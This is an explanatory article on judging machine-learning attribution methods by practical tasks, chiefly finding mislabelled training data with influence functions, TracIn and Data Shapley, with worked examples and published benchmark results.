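# Scoring attribution methods by practical tasks: finding mislabelled data, pruning network parts and flipping predictions

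## Attribution scores and how a task can grade them

An attribution method estimates how much different things contributed to a machine-learning model's behaviour, such as a single prediction or the model's overall accuracy. It can give scores to parts of the input, examples in the training data or parts of the model itself. Engineers use the scores to debug models, clean datasets and decide which parts of a network they can remove.

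The true contributions are usually unknown, so researchers cannot check attribution scores against them directly. Instead, they often rate a method by how well its scores help with a practical task, such as finding wrong labels in a training set, shrinking a network or changing a model's answer.

### Three kinds of attribution

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) sorts attribution methods by what they score. Feature attribution scores the parts of one input. If a model predicts diabetes from a patient's blood glucose, body mass index, blood pressure and age, feature attribution scores each of these values for that patient. Data attribution scores training examples. If a spam filter keeps sending a bank's emails to the junk folder, the highest scores should go to the training emails that pushed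 the filter towards this mistake. Researchers also call this data valuation when the scores are for the model's overall performance. Component attribution scores the model's internal parts. A phone app that recognises dogs in photos may contain a few thousand small image filters, and component attribution scores each filter's contribution to the answer "dog".

Researchers choose what counts as a component. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, used the 2,306 filters of a small image classifier as its components, but in a larger model they used 82,944 individual rows of weights. In language models, the components may be neurons or attention heads, which pass information between words.

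The three kinds grew up in separate research communities, yet Zhang and colleagues find the same three techniques in all of them.

| | Perturbation | Gradients | Linear approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | Cover part of a photo with a grey square and run the model again | Compute how fast the output changes as each pixel changes | Hide random groups of features, then fit one weight per feature |
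| Training data | Delete an example, retrain and compare | Compare the gradient of the training example's loss with that of the test example's loss | Retrain on random subsets, then fit one weight per example |
| Components | Switch off a filter and run the model again | Estimate the effect of the switch from the slope | Switch off random sets of filters, then fit one weight per filter |

Perturbation is the most direct of these, but for training data it also takes the most computation, because each deletion requires a new training run. Gradients estimate the effect of a change without making it. They need only one or a few passes through the model, but they describe very small changes and can mislead about large ones. Influence functions use gradients and curvature to estimate how a model's loss would change if one training example had more or less weight.

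Linear approximation assumes that contributions add up. For components, Shah and colleagues write it as

f(z, C′) ≈ b + the sum of wᵢ over all components i outside C′

where f(z, C′) is the model's output on input z after the researcher switches off the set C′, wᵢ is the score of component i, and b is a constant. For each image they gave to the small classifier, they switched off a random tenth of the filters, recorded the output, repeated this 50,000 times and fitted the weights by ordinary regression. Nothing guarantees that a sum will describe a network full of interactions. In their experiments, though, the predicted outputs correlated well with the real ones for sets of filters that the regression had never seen.

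Ablation means switching off a component or replacing its activity with a reference value. The leave-one-out effect of a training example is the change in the model's output when researchers remove that example and retrain. Data Shapley is the example's average contribution to performance over all subsets of the other examples, with every subset size weighted equally. Leave-one-out effects and Data Shapley values can differ a lot. For example, if a dataset contains the same useful email twice, each copy has a leave-one-out effect near zero because the other copy remains. Data Shapley still gives both copies credit, because adding the email improves performance on the many subsets that contain neither copy.

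### Why there is no answer key

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, ran four feature attribution methods on one diabetes prediction by one neural network. SHAP, a method from game theory, scored the patient's body mass index as evidence against diabetes. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients on the way from a reference input to the real one, scored it as evidence for diabetes. Such disagreement is common. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean an identical order.

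"Contribution" has no single meaning, so more careful measurement would not settle such a dispute. To find out what the glucose reading contributed, one has to decide whether the model would have received a zero, the population average or another patient's value instead. Each choice gives a different, correctly computed answer. Sarpong and Commey count five choices of this kind in a feature attribution method. They conclude that no method is free of assumptions and that asking which of two explanations is correct is usually ill-posed.

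Grading attribution scores also depends on what they are supposed to reflect. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish the features that determine the label in the world from the features that the model relies on. These features differ whenever a model has learned a shortcut. As Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) point out in *WOMBAT*, a chemist who sees a high score on an irrelevant atom cannot tell from the score alone whether the attribution method or the model failed.

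Researchers can know which inputs an attribution method should score highest if they build the model themselves. Matuszek and colleagues set the weights of 14 networks by hand so that each detects a particular group of atoms in a molecule, and confirmed that the networks made no mistakes on millions of molecules. They then tested whether attribution methods rank the atoms in the group above all others. For 11 of the 14 networks, Integrated Gradients did so on every molecule containing the group. That number fell to one when the researchers changed the formula for the networks' last step in a way that kept the answers the same, so the quality of the scores depended on how the networks computed their answers.

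Miró-Nicolau and colleagues instead trained ordinary models on artificial data from which they could cleanly remove a part, and used the resulting change in output as the answer key. None of the nine methods they tried matched the key consistently. Plain gradients scored 0.98 out of 1 for similarity to the key on simple three-column tables, but 0.38 on silhouettes of birds. The researchers add that artificial settings may not be as complex as real ones, which is a reason to keep testing methods on models trained on real data, where no key exists.

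### Three ways of judging the scores

For ordinary models, Zhang and colleagues distinguish counterfactual, task-specific and human evaluation.

Counterfactual evaluation compares attribution scores with what happens when researchers remove or alter the scored elements. They may keep only the high-scoring elements and see whether the behaviour survives, or remove those elements and see whether it disappears. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) applies the second check to models that learn from large collections of synthetic tables. Removing the tenth of the pretraining tasks with the highest scores shifted the behaviour under study by 0.012, compared with 0.004 for a random tenth. Zhang and colleagues value this kind of evaluation for its concreteness, but note that it can require a prohibitive amount of computation for training data and that removing elements individually may miss interactions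 between them. The linear datamodeling score, which checks attributions against models retrained on random subsets, needs less computation but still takes hundreds of training runs, according to *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for data attribution in language models by Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025).

Human evaluation asks experts or users whether the scores make sense to them. Many regard it as the gold standard, but Zhang and colleagues accept this only in certain cases, because human judgement is subjective, open to bias and expensive to collect. It is also rare. Rawal and colleagues cite a count of roughly 300 papers proposing new explanation methods, of which one in seven included a user study and one in three offered only anecdotes. They also note that an explanation of an image model's output often passes as good if it highlights the region a person would look at, whether or not the model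 used that region.

Task-specific evaluation measures how much attribution scores help with a practical job. In the examples Zhang and colleagues give, feature scores can help to find changes that flip a prediction, data scores can help to find mislabelled training examples, and component scores can help to choose which parts of a network to prune, or permanently remove. Such tests are usually easier to run than counterfactual ones, and they measure something that a user of the method wants. However, Zhang and colleagues warn that the findings may not carry over to other tasks or domains. This warning is a judgement in a position paper, and they give no experiment to show how often or how badly results fail to carry over.

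*dattri* (2024), a software library for data attribution, makes a similar distinction between metrics that measure how well scores predict the outputs of retrained models and metrics that come from applications. Jiao and colleagues regard the two as complementary because retraining tests alone do not show how useful a method will be in an application.

### The recipe for a task test

Task tests differ in their details but follow a common procedure, which Jiao and colleagues divide into scoring, selecting a subset and running the task. In the spam filter example, an engineer computes a score for each of the 10,000 training emails and sorts them, with the most suspicious first. The engineer then acts on the ranking, for instance by rereading the first 200 emails and correcting any wrong labels. Finally, the engineer measures the outcome by counting the wrong labels found or by retraining the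 filter and checking its accuracy.

The outcome means little on its own, because rereading 200 emails picked at random would also turn up some wrong labels. The first comparison is therefore with a random ranking. The second is with a non-attribution baseline, a simpler way of doing the same job. For finding wrong labels, this baseline might rank emails by loss, the size of the model's error on each one. For finding the source of a fact, it might search for texts with similar words.

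An experiment by Jiao and colleagues shows how much the judgement of an attribution method depends on what it is compared with. They selected extra training examples for Llama 3 8B, an open language model, to raise its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Three random selections gave scores of 60.9, 59.4 and 60.2 per cent. LESS, an attribution method designed for language models, gave 60.0. LESS would have appeared slightly better than chance if the second random selection had been the only comparison, but its score falls within the range of the three and so appears no better than chance. A baseline called RDS+, which compares the model's internal representations of texts and involves no attribution, reached 62.4 with roughly half the computation LESS required.

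A task test grades both the attribution scores and the rule used to select from the ranking they produce. In one set of experiments, Jiao and colleagues added some randomness to the selection to keep the chosen examples varied. At very high or very low settings of that randomness, the same attribution method could do better or worse than random selection. Two methods are therefore comparable only if they use the same rule, but in some published comparisons only the proposed method had a diversity step.

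### AUC, precision, recall and F1

When the task is to find bad items, such as mislabelled examples, researchers often report the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of bad items caught against the share of good items wrongly flagged, as the cut-off moves down the ranking. Google's *Classification*, a course page for developers, describes AUC as the probability that a randomly chosen item of the wanted class ranks above a randomly chosen item of the other class. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and a random one averages 0.5. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025), for example, uses AUC on a training set with 10 per cent of its labels flipped at random, where it equals the chance that a mislabelled example ranks above a clean one.

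Suppose a method ranks five training examples, two of them bad, in this order: bad, good, bad, good, good. Pairing each bad example with each good one gives six pairs. The first bad example ranks above all three good ones, so three pairs are in the right order. The second ranks above two good ones, which adds two more. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

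Precision and recall depend on where one stops reading. Precision is the share of the selected examples that are really bad, and recall is the share of all bad examples that the selection contains. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An engineer who checks the first two examples in the list above finds one of the two bad ones, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. Checking the third as well raises recall to 1, precision to 2/3 and F1 to 0.8. Google advises developers to favour recall when missed cases do serious harm, and precision when it matters that flagged cases are right.

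AUC can make a method look better than it is when bad items are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 training examples have wrong labels, and a method ranks 100 good examples first, then all the bad ones, then the rest. Each bad example still outranks 9,800 of the 9,900 good ones, so the AUC is 0.99, but someone who checked only the top 100 would find no wrong labels. Google recommends AUC for comparing models when the two classes are roughly balanced. Jiao and colleagues, who hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones, instead reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which is much lower in a case like this.

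### Useful for the task, or true to the model

A good result on a task test could support both the claim that the method is useful for that task and the claim that its scores correctly describe what the model's behaviour depends on. It directly supports the first claim if the method beat the baselines and the next user has similar data and a similar model. For some purposes, usefulness is enough. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies how networks work inside, announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks and would measure its progress on proxy tasks.

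The second claim needs more argument, because scores can succeed at a task without being correct. A mislabelled example tends to have a high loss because the rest of the data contradicts its label. Sorting by loss may therefore find wrong labels, even though loss doesn't estimate how much the example contributed to any other prediction. An attribution method may do well at this task for the same reason.

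Accurate scores can also fail a task. Suppose two filters in a network do the same work. Ablating either one alone changes nothing, so a score near zero is correct for both. An engineer who prunes the lowest-scoring filters will then remove both and damage the network. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness with respect to a stated family of interventions. Scores must predict the effects of those interventions within a set tolerance, and training must have exposed the model to such altered states. Leaving the training condition aside, the filters' scores are faithful for ablating either filter alone but not for ablating both together, as the engineer did.

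Researchers sometimes use the first claim to support the second. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) proposes a gold standard for cases where only the finished model is available, which is to train that model a little further with and without an example and compare the results. It argues mainly that this is the natural counterpart of retraining from scratch. As further support, it reports an experiment with a fifth of the labels flipped, in which the resulting scores separated flipped from unflipped examples almost perfectly on one dataset. This is good evidence that the procedure can find wrong labels, but weaker evidence that it is a gold standard, because a score not designed to measure influence might do the same.

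*From Behavior to Provenance* addresses this gap with an experiment. Some of the synthetic pretraining tasks came from a generator with a built-in shortcut, and a ranking might place those tasks high only because of their type, without identifying which ones mattered to the model. The experiment therefore compared tasks within the shortcut group. Removing highly ranked tasks still changed the model's behaviour more than removing others, and the type of task could not explain that difference.

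## Finding training examples mislabelled on purpose

Mislabel detection is a standard test for data attribution, and benchmarks such as OpenDataVal and dattri include it. Researchers take a dataset whose labels they trust, change some of the labels, and check whether they can use an attribution method's scores to find the changed examples. Since they made the changes themselves, they know which examples a good ranking should put first.

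### How the test works

In the earlier spam filter example, the researchers pick 1,000 of the 10,000 training emails at random and swap their labels, so that spam becomes "not spam" and vice versa. They train the filter on all 10,000 emails. Then they compute each email's self-influence, meaning its influence on the filter's loss on that same email, and sort the emails from highest to lowest.

Researchers then simulate a reviewer who reads down the list and corrects each wrong label. If the first 2,000 emails include 800 of the altered ones, the reviewer finds 80 per cent of the errors by checking 20 per cent of the data. In a random order, the first 2,000 emails would include about 200. Researchers usually plot the share of errors found against the share of data checked, or report the AUC of the whole ranking. Some also retrain the filter on the corrected labels, because some errors harm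 it more than others and counting errors gives them all equal weight.

The simulated reviewer never makes a mistake, so a real one would gain less from the same ranking. Human labelling errors in the original dataset count as correct labels, so a method loses points for ranking them high.

### Influence functions

Measuring self-influence directly would require retraining the filter once for each email. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) avoids this retraining by using influence functions, which come from robust statistics.

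Write L(z, θ) for the loss on example z of a model with parameters θ, and R(θ) for the average loss over the n training examples. Training looks for the parameters θ̂ that make R as small as possible. If example z gets a little extra weight ε, training minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ) instead and arrives at slightly different parameters, θ̂ + Δ. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0

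The gradient of R was zero at θ̂ and grows roughly in proportion to the distance moved, so ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) ≈ HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply R curves in each direction. For a small ε, the gradient of L is close to its value at θ̂. Solving for Δ gives

Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

Multiplying this shift by the gradient of the loss on another example z′ gives the effect on that loss. Removing z is the same as giving it an extra weight of −1/n, so removal changes the loss on z′ by about

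(1/n) ∇L(z′, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Self-influence is the case in which z′ is z itself, usually without the factor 1/n:

self-influence of z = ∇L(z, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

An example's self-influence is high when the model would predict its label much worse without having trained on it. Some papers give self-influence a minus sign because extra weight on an example lowers the loss on that example, but the ranking depends only on the size.

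The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that R curves upwards in every direction. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) explains that neural networks usually violate these conditions. Practitioners therefore replace H with an approximation that never curves downwards, and add a small constant so that it has an inverse. H is also too large to handle easily, because it has a row and a column for every parameter. With a million parameters, it has a trillion entries. Koh and Liang computed the product of H⁻¹ and a gradient by repeated approximation, without writing H out.

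### TracIn

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, proposed TracIn, which follows the training run itself and does not ask what would happen without an example. Each time training uses an example z, it moves the parameters a small step against the gradient of the loss on z. If η is the step size, this lowers the loss on another example z′ by about

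η ∇L(z, θ) · ∇L(z′, θ)

The product is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, so that a step taken for z also lowers the loss on z′. The influence of z on z′ is the sum of these reductions over all the steps that used z. In the ideal version, which uses the exact change in loss at every step, the influences of all training examples on z′ add up to the total fall in its loss during training.

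Replaying every step of a long run is impractical, so the working version uses checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved at intervals:

TracIn(z, z′) = the sum over checkpoints i of ηᵢ ∇L(z, θᵢ) · ∇L(z′, θᵢ)

For self-influence the two gradients are the same, and the score is the sum of their squared lengths, weighted by step size. It needs no Hessian. (Cosine similarity, a variant that divides out the lengths, is useless here because it gives every example the same self-influence.)

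Suppose a mislabelled email has gradients of length 3, 2 and 0.1 at three checkpoints, and a correctly labelled one has gradients of length 1, 0.2 and 0.1. With a step size of 0.1, TracIn gives them scores of 1.301 and 0.105. Their scores would be equal if TracIn used only the last checkpoint, because by then the filter has fitted the wrong label as well.

TracIn also relies on approximations. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls the ideal version unrealistic because it assumes that each step uses a single example and plain gradient descent. Garima and colleagues handled larger batches by giving each example its own share of the step. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that relying on selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2025)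 describes a common version, simplified further, that uses one set of parameters and a plain product of gradients. It also notes that studies of classifiers often use only the final layer's gradients. Published TracIn results may therefore come from rather different procedures.

### Why wrong labels score high

Least squares, the method behind ordinary regression, shows the reason exactly. Suppose the spam filter is a linear formula fitted to labels of 1 for spam and 0 for other emails. The residual r is the label minus the prediction, and the loss is r²/2. If x is the list of an email's features and X is the table of all the emails' features, the gradient of the loss is −rx and the Hessian is XᵀX/n. Putting these into the formula for self-influence gives

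self-influence = n × r² × h, where h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

The quantity h is the email's leverage, which measures how unusual the email's features are compared with those of the other training emails, on a scale from 0 to 1. The leverages add up to the number of parameters, so a filter with five parameters and 100 training emails has an average leverage of 0.05.

For example, the filter might predict 0.9 for two ordinary spam emails with this average leverage. One is correctly labelled 1, so its residual is 0.1 and its self-influence is 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.05. The other is mislabelled 0, so its residual has a size of 0.9 and its self-influence is 100 × 0.81 × 0.05 = 4.05, which is 81 times as high. The filter learned what spam looks like from the other emails, so its prediction is far from the wrong label.

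The same thing happens in a filter that outputs probabilities. By Koh and Liang's formula for logistic regression, self-influence is proportional to (1 − p)², where p is the probability the filter gives to the dataset's label. That factor is 0.0025 when p is 95 per cent and 0.9025 when p is 5 per cent. Koh and Liang describe the rest of the formula, which contains the inverse Hessian, as the "resistance" of the other training examples to the removal of this one.

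Influence functions score an example partly by how badly the model fits it, which helps them find errors but can make them misleading about contributions. Yang, Gu and Sun (2025) point out in *Integrated Influence* that under squared loss, an example the model fits exactly has no influence on any prediction, because its residual is zero. They illustrate this with a curve fitted through several points. Deleting one point on the curve leaves the curve unchanged, so that point gets a score of zero for a prediction right next to it, although it and its neighbours together determine the curve there. This does no harm in mislabel detection, since a perfectly fitted example is rarely mislabelled.

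### What a ranking by loss can do

In the least-squares formula, self-influence is 2n times the loss times the leverage. If all emails had the same leverage, ranking them by self-influence or by loss would give the same order. The loss takes very little computation, so success at finding mislabelled emails is evidence for an attribution method only if the method does better than ranking by loss.

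Leverage can help or hurt. The table shows five of the 100 emails, with made-up residuals.

| Email | Residual (size) | Leverage | Loss | Self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, correct label | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary but hard to classify, correct label | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 1.25 |
| Unusual, correct label | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.045 | 4.5 |
| Ordinary, wrong label | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.405 | 4.05 |
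| Unusual, wrong label | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.101 | 10.1 |

Training on the unusual mislabelled email shifted the filter's formula to fit it. Its residual is 0.45, but would be 0.9 if the filter had trained without it. Its loss is therefore lower than that of the hard email, whose label is correct, so a reviewer who ranks emails by loss would check the hard email first. Self-influence corrects for this shift and ranks the unusual mislabelled email first, but it also ranks the unusual email with the correct label above the ordinary mislabelled one. Each ranking puts one of the six pairs of mislabelled and correctly labelled emails in the wrong order, so both have an AUC of 5/6.

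In this example, leverage adds information about influence but doesn't improve the test result. Which ranking does better on a real dataset depends on whether the unusual examples tend to be the mislabelled ones.

TracIn is just as close to a loss ranking when it uses only the final layer of a classifier. The squared length of that layer's gradient is the squared error in the predicted probabilities times the squared length of the network's internal representation of the input. The error therefore determines the ranking unless the representations vary a lot in length. A fair loss baseline for TracIn would average the loss over the same checkpoints, because a network that has fitted the wrong labels by the end of training has a low final loss on those examples.

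### The tests of 2017 and 2020

Koh and Liang ran the test on a spam filter based on logistic regression. They flipped a random 10 per cent of the training labels and simulated a reviewer who checked emails in order of self-influence, in order of training loss or at random. The reviewer repaired the dataset with the fewest checks when using self-influence. Logistic regression satisfies the assumptions behind influence functions, so this advantage may not carry over to deep networks.

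Garima and colleagues applied the test to deep networks and made the errors more realistic. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photos in ten classes. They first trained a network on the correct labels, then changed the labels of 10 per cent of the images, giving each the wrong class that this network scored highest. A network trained on the altered labels reached 87.0 per cent accuracy on new images, compared with 93.4 per cent for the one trained on the correct labels.

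TracIn was computed from the final layer at nine checkpoints spread over 270 passes through the data. The first 20 per cent of its ranking, or 10,000 images, contained over 4,000 of the altered images, more than 80 per cent of the total. Influence functions and representer points, a method that expresses each prediction as a weighted sum over the training examples, each found under 2,500, less than half, in their first 10,000. Checking 10,000 images at random would have found about 1,000. Correcting the labels found by TracIn also improved the network's accuracy more than correcting those found by either alternative.

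Using several checkpoints seems to have helped because the network learned different classes at different times. With an early checkpoint, many of the mislabelled images at the top of the ranking were deer and frogs, while trucks were prominent with one from the middle of training. Weighting all checkpoints equally gave similar results. TracIn also did best on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where tracing every training step found errors only slightly faster than using checkpoints.

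TracIn found mislabelled examples better than two other attribution methods. Garima and colleagues acknowledge that some detection methods do not use influence, but they did not compare TracIn with a ranking by loss. It is therefore unclear how much of TracIn's advantage came from tracing influence and how much from detecting, at several stages of training, that the network got an image wrong. By the end of training, the network had fitted 99.6 per cent of its training labels, so it must have fitted nearly all the wrong ones too. This put any method that used only the finished network at a disadvantage.

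### Tests from 2024 and 2025

Later tests have mostly used random label flips and small training sets. Yang and colleagues flipped 10 per cent of the labels in sets of 1,000 images to test their method, Integrated Influence, which adds up an example's influence as its label moves gradually from a neutral value to the real one. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) used the same number of images and share of errors, but with a network already trained on a much larger image collection. The paper's method, data value embedding, estimates the effect of removing an example from the training step that used it. In the table of AUCs, the first two columns come from Yang and colleagues and the last from Wang and colleagues.

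| Method | MNIST, small network | CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | CIFAR-10, pretrained ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.869 | out of memory | 0.654 |
| TracIn | 0.853 | 0.677 | not tested |
| TRAK | 0.866 | 0.728 | 0.511 |
| Integrated Influence | 0.885 | 0.736 | not tested |
| Data value embedding | not tested | not tested | 0.667 |
| Data Shapley | not tested | not tested | 0.582 |
| KNN-Shapley | not tested | not tested | 0.760 |

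Yang and colleagues say that all methods achieve similar AUCs. On MNIST, the best and worst differ by 0.032. With only 100 wrong labels to find, chance alone can move an AUC of this size by about 0.02, so the test barely separates the methods. They may all respond to the same signal, the model's error on the example. A loss baseline would have tested this, but the paper doesn't include one.

An AUC can depend heavily on the experiment. TRAK, which compresses gradients by random projection and usually averages over several models, scored 0.728 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in one paper and 0.511, close to chance, on the same number in Wang and colleagues' paper. They attribute their low score to the lack of averaging, which TRAK often needs. The two papers also used different networks and training settings.

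KNN-Shapley performed best in their test. It computes Shapley values for a simpler classifier, which labels each image by a vote among its five nearest neighbours in the network's internal representation. An image gets a poor score if its neighbours have other labels, which suits the task very well. However, the scores describe the neighbour classifier, not the network. Data Shapley, which describes the network, reached only 0.582. Wang and colleagues attribute this to noise, because even 1,000 training runs give only rough estimates and each run is itself partly random.

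Another result in the same paper suggests that a method can be poor at estimating the effects of removing examples and still find wrong labels about as well as one that estimates them accurately. On small networks trained on MNIST, Wang and colleagues removed individual examples, retrained and compared the true effects with the estimates. Data value embedding's estimates correlated strongly with the true effects, while the influence function's correlated very weakly or almost not at all. Yet the two methods were about equally good at finding wrong labels, with AUCs of 0.667 and 0.654 and standard deviations of 0.031 and 0.054 over three runs. The two experiments used different networks, so this is not a clean comparison.

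Zhu and Cangelosi tested only influence functions, using four image datasets and networks up to the size of a vision transformer. They changed 10 per cent of the labels at random, retrained, and counted how many of the altered images appeared in the top 10 to 50 per cent of the self-influence ranking. They recommend self-influence over simpler signals, such as the size of the loss, because they say it has a firmer basis in theory. However, they report no loss ranking for comparison, and a firmer theoretical basis does not guarantee that reviewers get a better list of suspect images.

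### Scores from untrained networks

*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* includes an experiment on whether someone who cannot afford to train a model could still attribute its behaviour. The scores came from untrained networks with random weights, and the data were 1,000 images with 10 per cent of the labels flipped. TRAK ranked the flipped labels above the others more often than chance, and averaging over more random networks improved its results. Influence functions and TracIn also did better than chance, but by less, and representer points were close to chance.

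These mislabelling results are for small image classifiers: logistic regression and a three-layer network on MNIST, and a ResNet-9 that tells cats from dogs. The paper also includes an experiment on GPT-2, an early language model, before fine-tuning, but it measured how well the scores select training texts and predict the outputs of retrained models, so it provides no evidence about finding wrong labels in text.

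Random weights contain no information about which labels are right, so ranking examples by their loss in a random network would do no better than chance on average. TRAK can do better because it compares each example's gradient with the gradients of all the other examples, which depend on those examples' labels. An image of a 3 with the label 8 has a gradient unlike those of the other images with the label 8. TracIn computes self-influence without this comparison, so it should score 0.5 on average over many random networks. Its better result may be partly luck.

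Some attribution scores computed on an untrained network still identify wrong labels, even though no training example has influenced the network yet. The researchers reasonably see this as a low-compute way to clean data before training. It also means that an AUC above 0.5 in this test does not show that a method has traced anything the model learned.

### What makes wrong labels harder to find

How hard it is to find flipped labels depends heavily on the data. The further-training scores from *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* separated flipped from unflipped labels with an AUC of 0.995 on SST-2, where the model classifies a short text as positive or negative. The AUC was only 0.758 on a credit dataset and 0.627 on census data, where the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. A sentence usually makes its sentiment plain, but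 age, occupation and schooling don't determine what someone earns, so the model gives many correct income labels a low probability, which makes the wrong ones harder to pick out.

Wrong labels are also harder to find when they make up a larger share of the data, because together they can shift the model's predictions towards the wrong answer. For a group of nearly identical spam emails, the least-squares filter predicts the average of their labels. If a tenth of them are labelled "not spam", it predicts 0.9. This gives the residuals of 0.1 and 0.9 used earlier, and makes the self-influence of a wrong label 81 times that of a correct one. The ratio falls to 16 with a fifth of the labels wrong, to 2.25 with 40 per cent wrong, and to 1 with half wrong. Real emails vary, so more correct labels will rank above wrong ones as the ratio falls.

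The error rate also limits the share of errors a reviewer can find early on. If 20 per cent of the labels are wrong, a reviewer who checks the first 10 per cent of a perfectly ranked list finds only half of the errors. Results that give the share of errors found after checking a certain amount of the data are therefore comparable only at the same error rate.

The choice of wrong label changes the test in a similar way. A network might give a photo of a cat a probability of 30 per cent for "dog" and 0.1 per cent for "truck". A random flip may change the label to "truck", which gives a loss of about 6.9. The most plausible error, "dog", gives a loss of about 1.2, which many correctly labelled photos might match. Plausible errors also concentrate in one class. If 40 per cent of the cat photos have wrong labels spread at random over the nine other classes, each of those classes gets between 4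 and 5 per cent, and "cat" is still by far the most common label. If the wrong labels are all "dog", 60 per cent of the cat photos are labelled "cat" and 40 per cent "dog". With only two classes, as in spam filtering, there is only one possible wrong label, so this difference disappears.

Garima and colleagues therefore set a harder task in this respect than the later tests, which flipped labels at random. Even so, TracIn's result on their task implies an AUC of at least 0.69 and probably above 0.8, while Yang and colleagues measured 0.677 for TracIn on the same kind of photos. The earlier network had 50 times as many training images to learn each class from, which probably more than made up for the harder labels.

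## Finding real labelling mistakes

When researchers flip labels themselves, they know which labels are wrong and can score a ranking automatically. With real mistakes, people have to check the examples that a method flags. These checks directly measure the method's precision but not its recall, because nobody knows how many mistakes remain among the unflagged examples.

Suppose an engineer rereads the 200 most suspicious emails in a spam filter's training data and finds 80 wrong labels, a precision of 0.4. The engineer also rereads 200 emails picked at random from the other 9,800 and finds four wrong labels, or 2 per cent. That suggests about 196 mistakes among the 9,800, so the method found 80 of roughly 276, a recall of 0.29. But four mistakes are too few for a precise estimate, and the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.6.

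### Radiologists check Data Shapley values

Tang, Ghorbani and colleagues (2021), in *Data valuation for medical imaging using Shapley value*, tested Data Shapley on real mistakes in ChestX-ray14, a public collection of chest X-rays. Its labels came from software that searched the X-ray reports, so some were likely to be wrong. The researchers took 2,000 training images, 200 labelled as pneumonia, and used an existing neural network to turn each image into a list of features. They estimated each image's Data Shapley value for the accuracy of a logistic regression that detects pneumonia from those features.

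Three radiologists relabelled the 100 images with the lowest values, the 100 with the highest and 100 picked at random. By majority vote, 65 of the lowest-value images had wrong labels, compared with 22 of the highest-value and 20 of the random ones. Checking from the bottom of the ranking therefore found about three times as many mistakes as checking at random. If the random group was representative, about 400 of the 2,000 training labels were wrong, and the lowest 100 images included roughly a sixth of these mistakes.

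All 100 of the highest-value images were labelled "pneumonia". The radiologists disagreed with that label for 22 of them, but found some abnormality in each. Tang and colleagues suggest that such images still helped the model because true pneumonia cases were scarce. Data Shapley also measured accuracy against labels from the same software, which may have raised the values of some mislabelled images.

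In 57 of the 65 mislabelled low-value images, heatmaps suggested that the image's features contradicted its label. Ranking images by loss might have found many of the same ones, but the radiologists did not check such a ranking.

### Mistakes in benchmark test sets

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for labelling mistakes in ten widely used test sets. They did not use attribution, because a test example does not affect the model unless someone trains on it.

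They used confident learning, which starts from the predictions of a model that was not trained on the examples being checked. The method compares these predictions with the given labels to estimate how often examples of each class are labelled as each other class, and from that the total number of wrong labels. If the estimate is 275, it flags the 275 examples whose given label has the lowest probability relative to the most probable alternative.

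Five crowd workers then looked at each flagged example, or at a sample of the flagged examples in the two largest datasets. Northcutt and colleagues counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. The table shows six of the ten datasets.

| Test set | Flagged and checked | Confirmed as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 100 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10 (photos) | 275 | 54 |
| ImageNet (photos) | 5,440 | 2,916 |
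| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 725 |
| 20 Newsgroups (messages) | 93 | 82 |
| AudioSet (sounds) | 307 | 275 |

Precision averaged 51 per cent across the datasets but ranged from 15 per cent on MNIST to 90 per cent on AudioSet, so precision on one dataset is a poor guide to precision on another.

To estimate how many mistakes confident learning had missed, experts also reviewed about 1,900 ImageNet images, half of them unflagged. They judged 41 per cent of the flagged labels and 16 per cent of the unflagged ones to be wrong. Since 89 per cent of ImageNet's images were unflagged, this raised the estimated error rate from 6 per cent to nearly 20 per cent. By these figures, the method had flagged only about a quarter of the mistakes.

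However, more than half of the mistakes in the unflagged group were incomplete labels, on images that showed both the labelled class and another one. If only labels with a single clear correction count as mistakes, the method's recall, the share of mistakes it flagged, rises to about two fifths.

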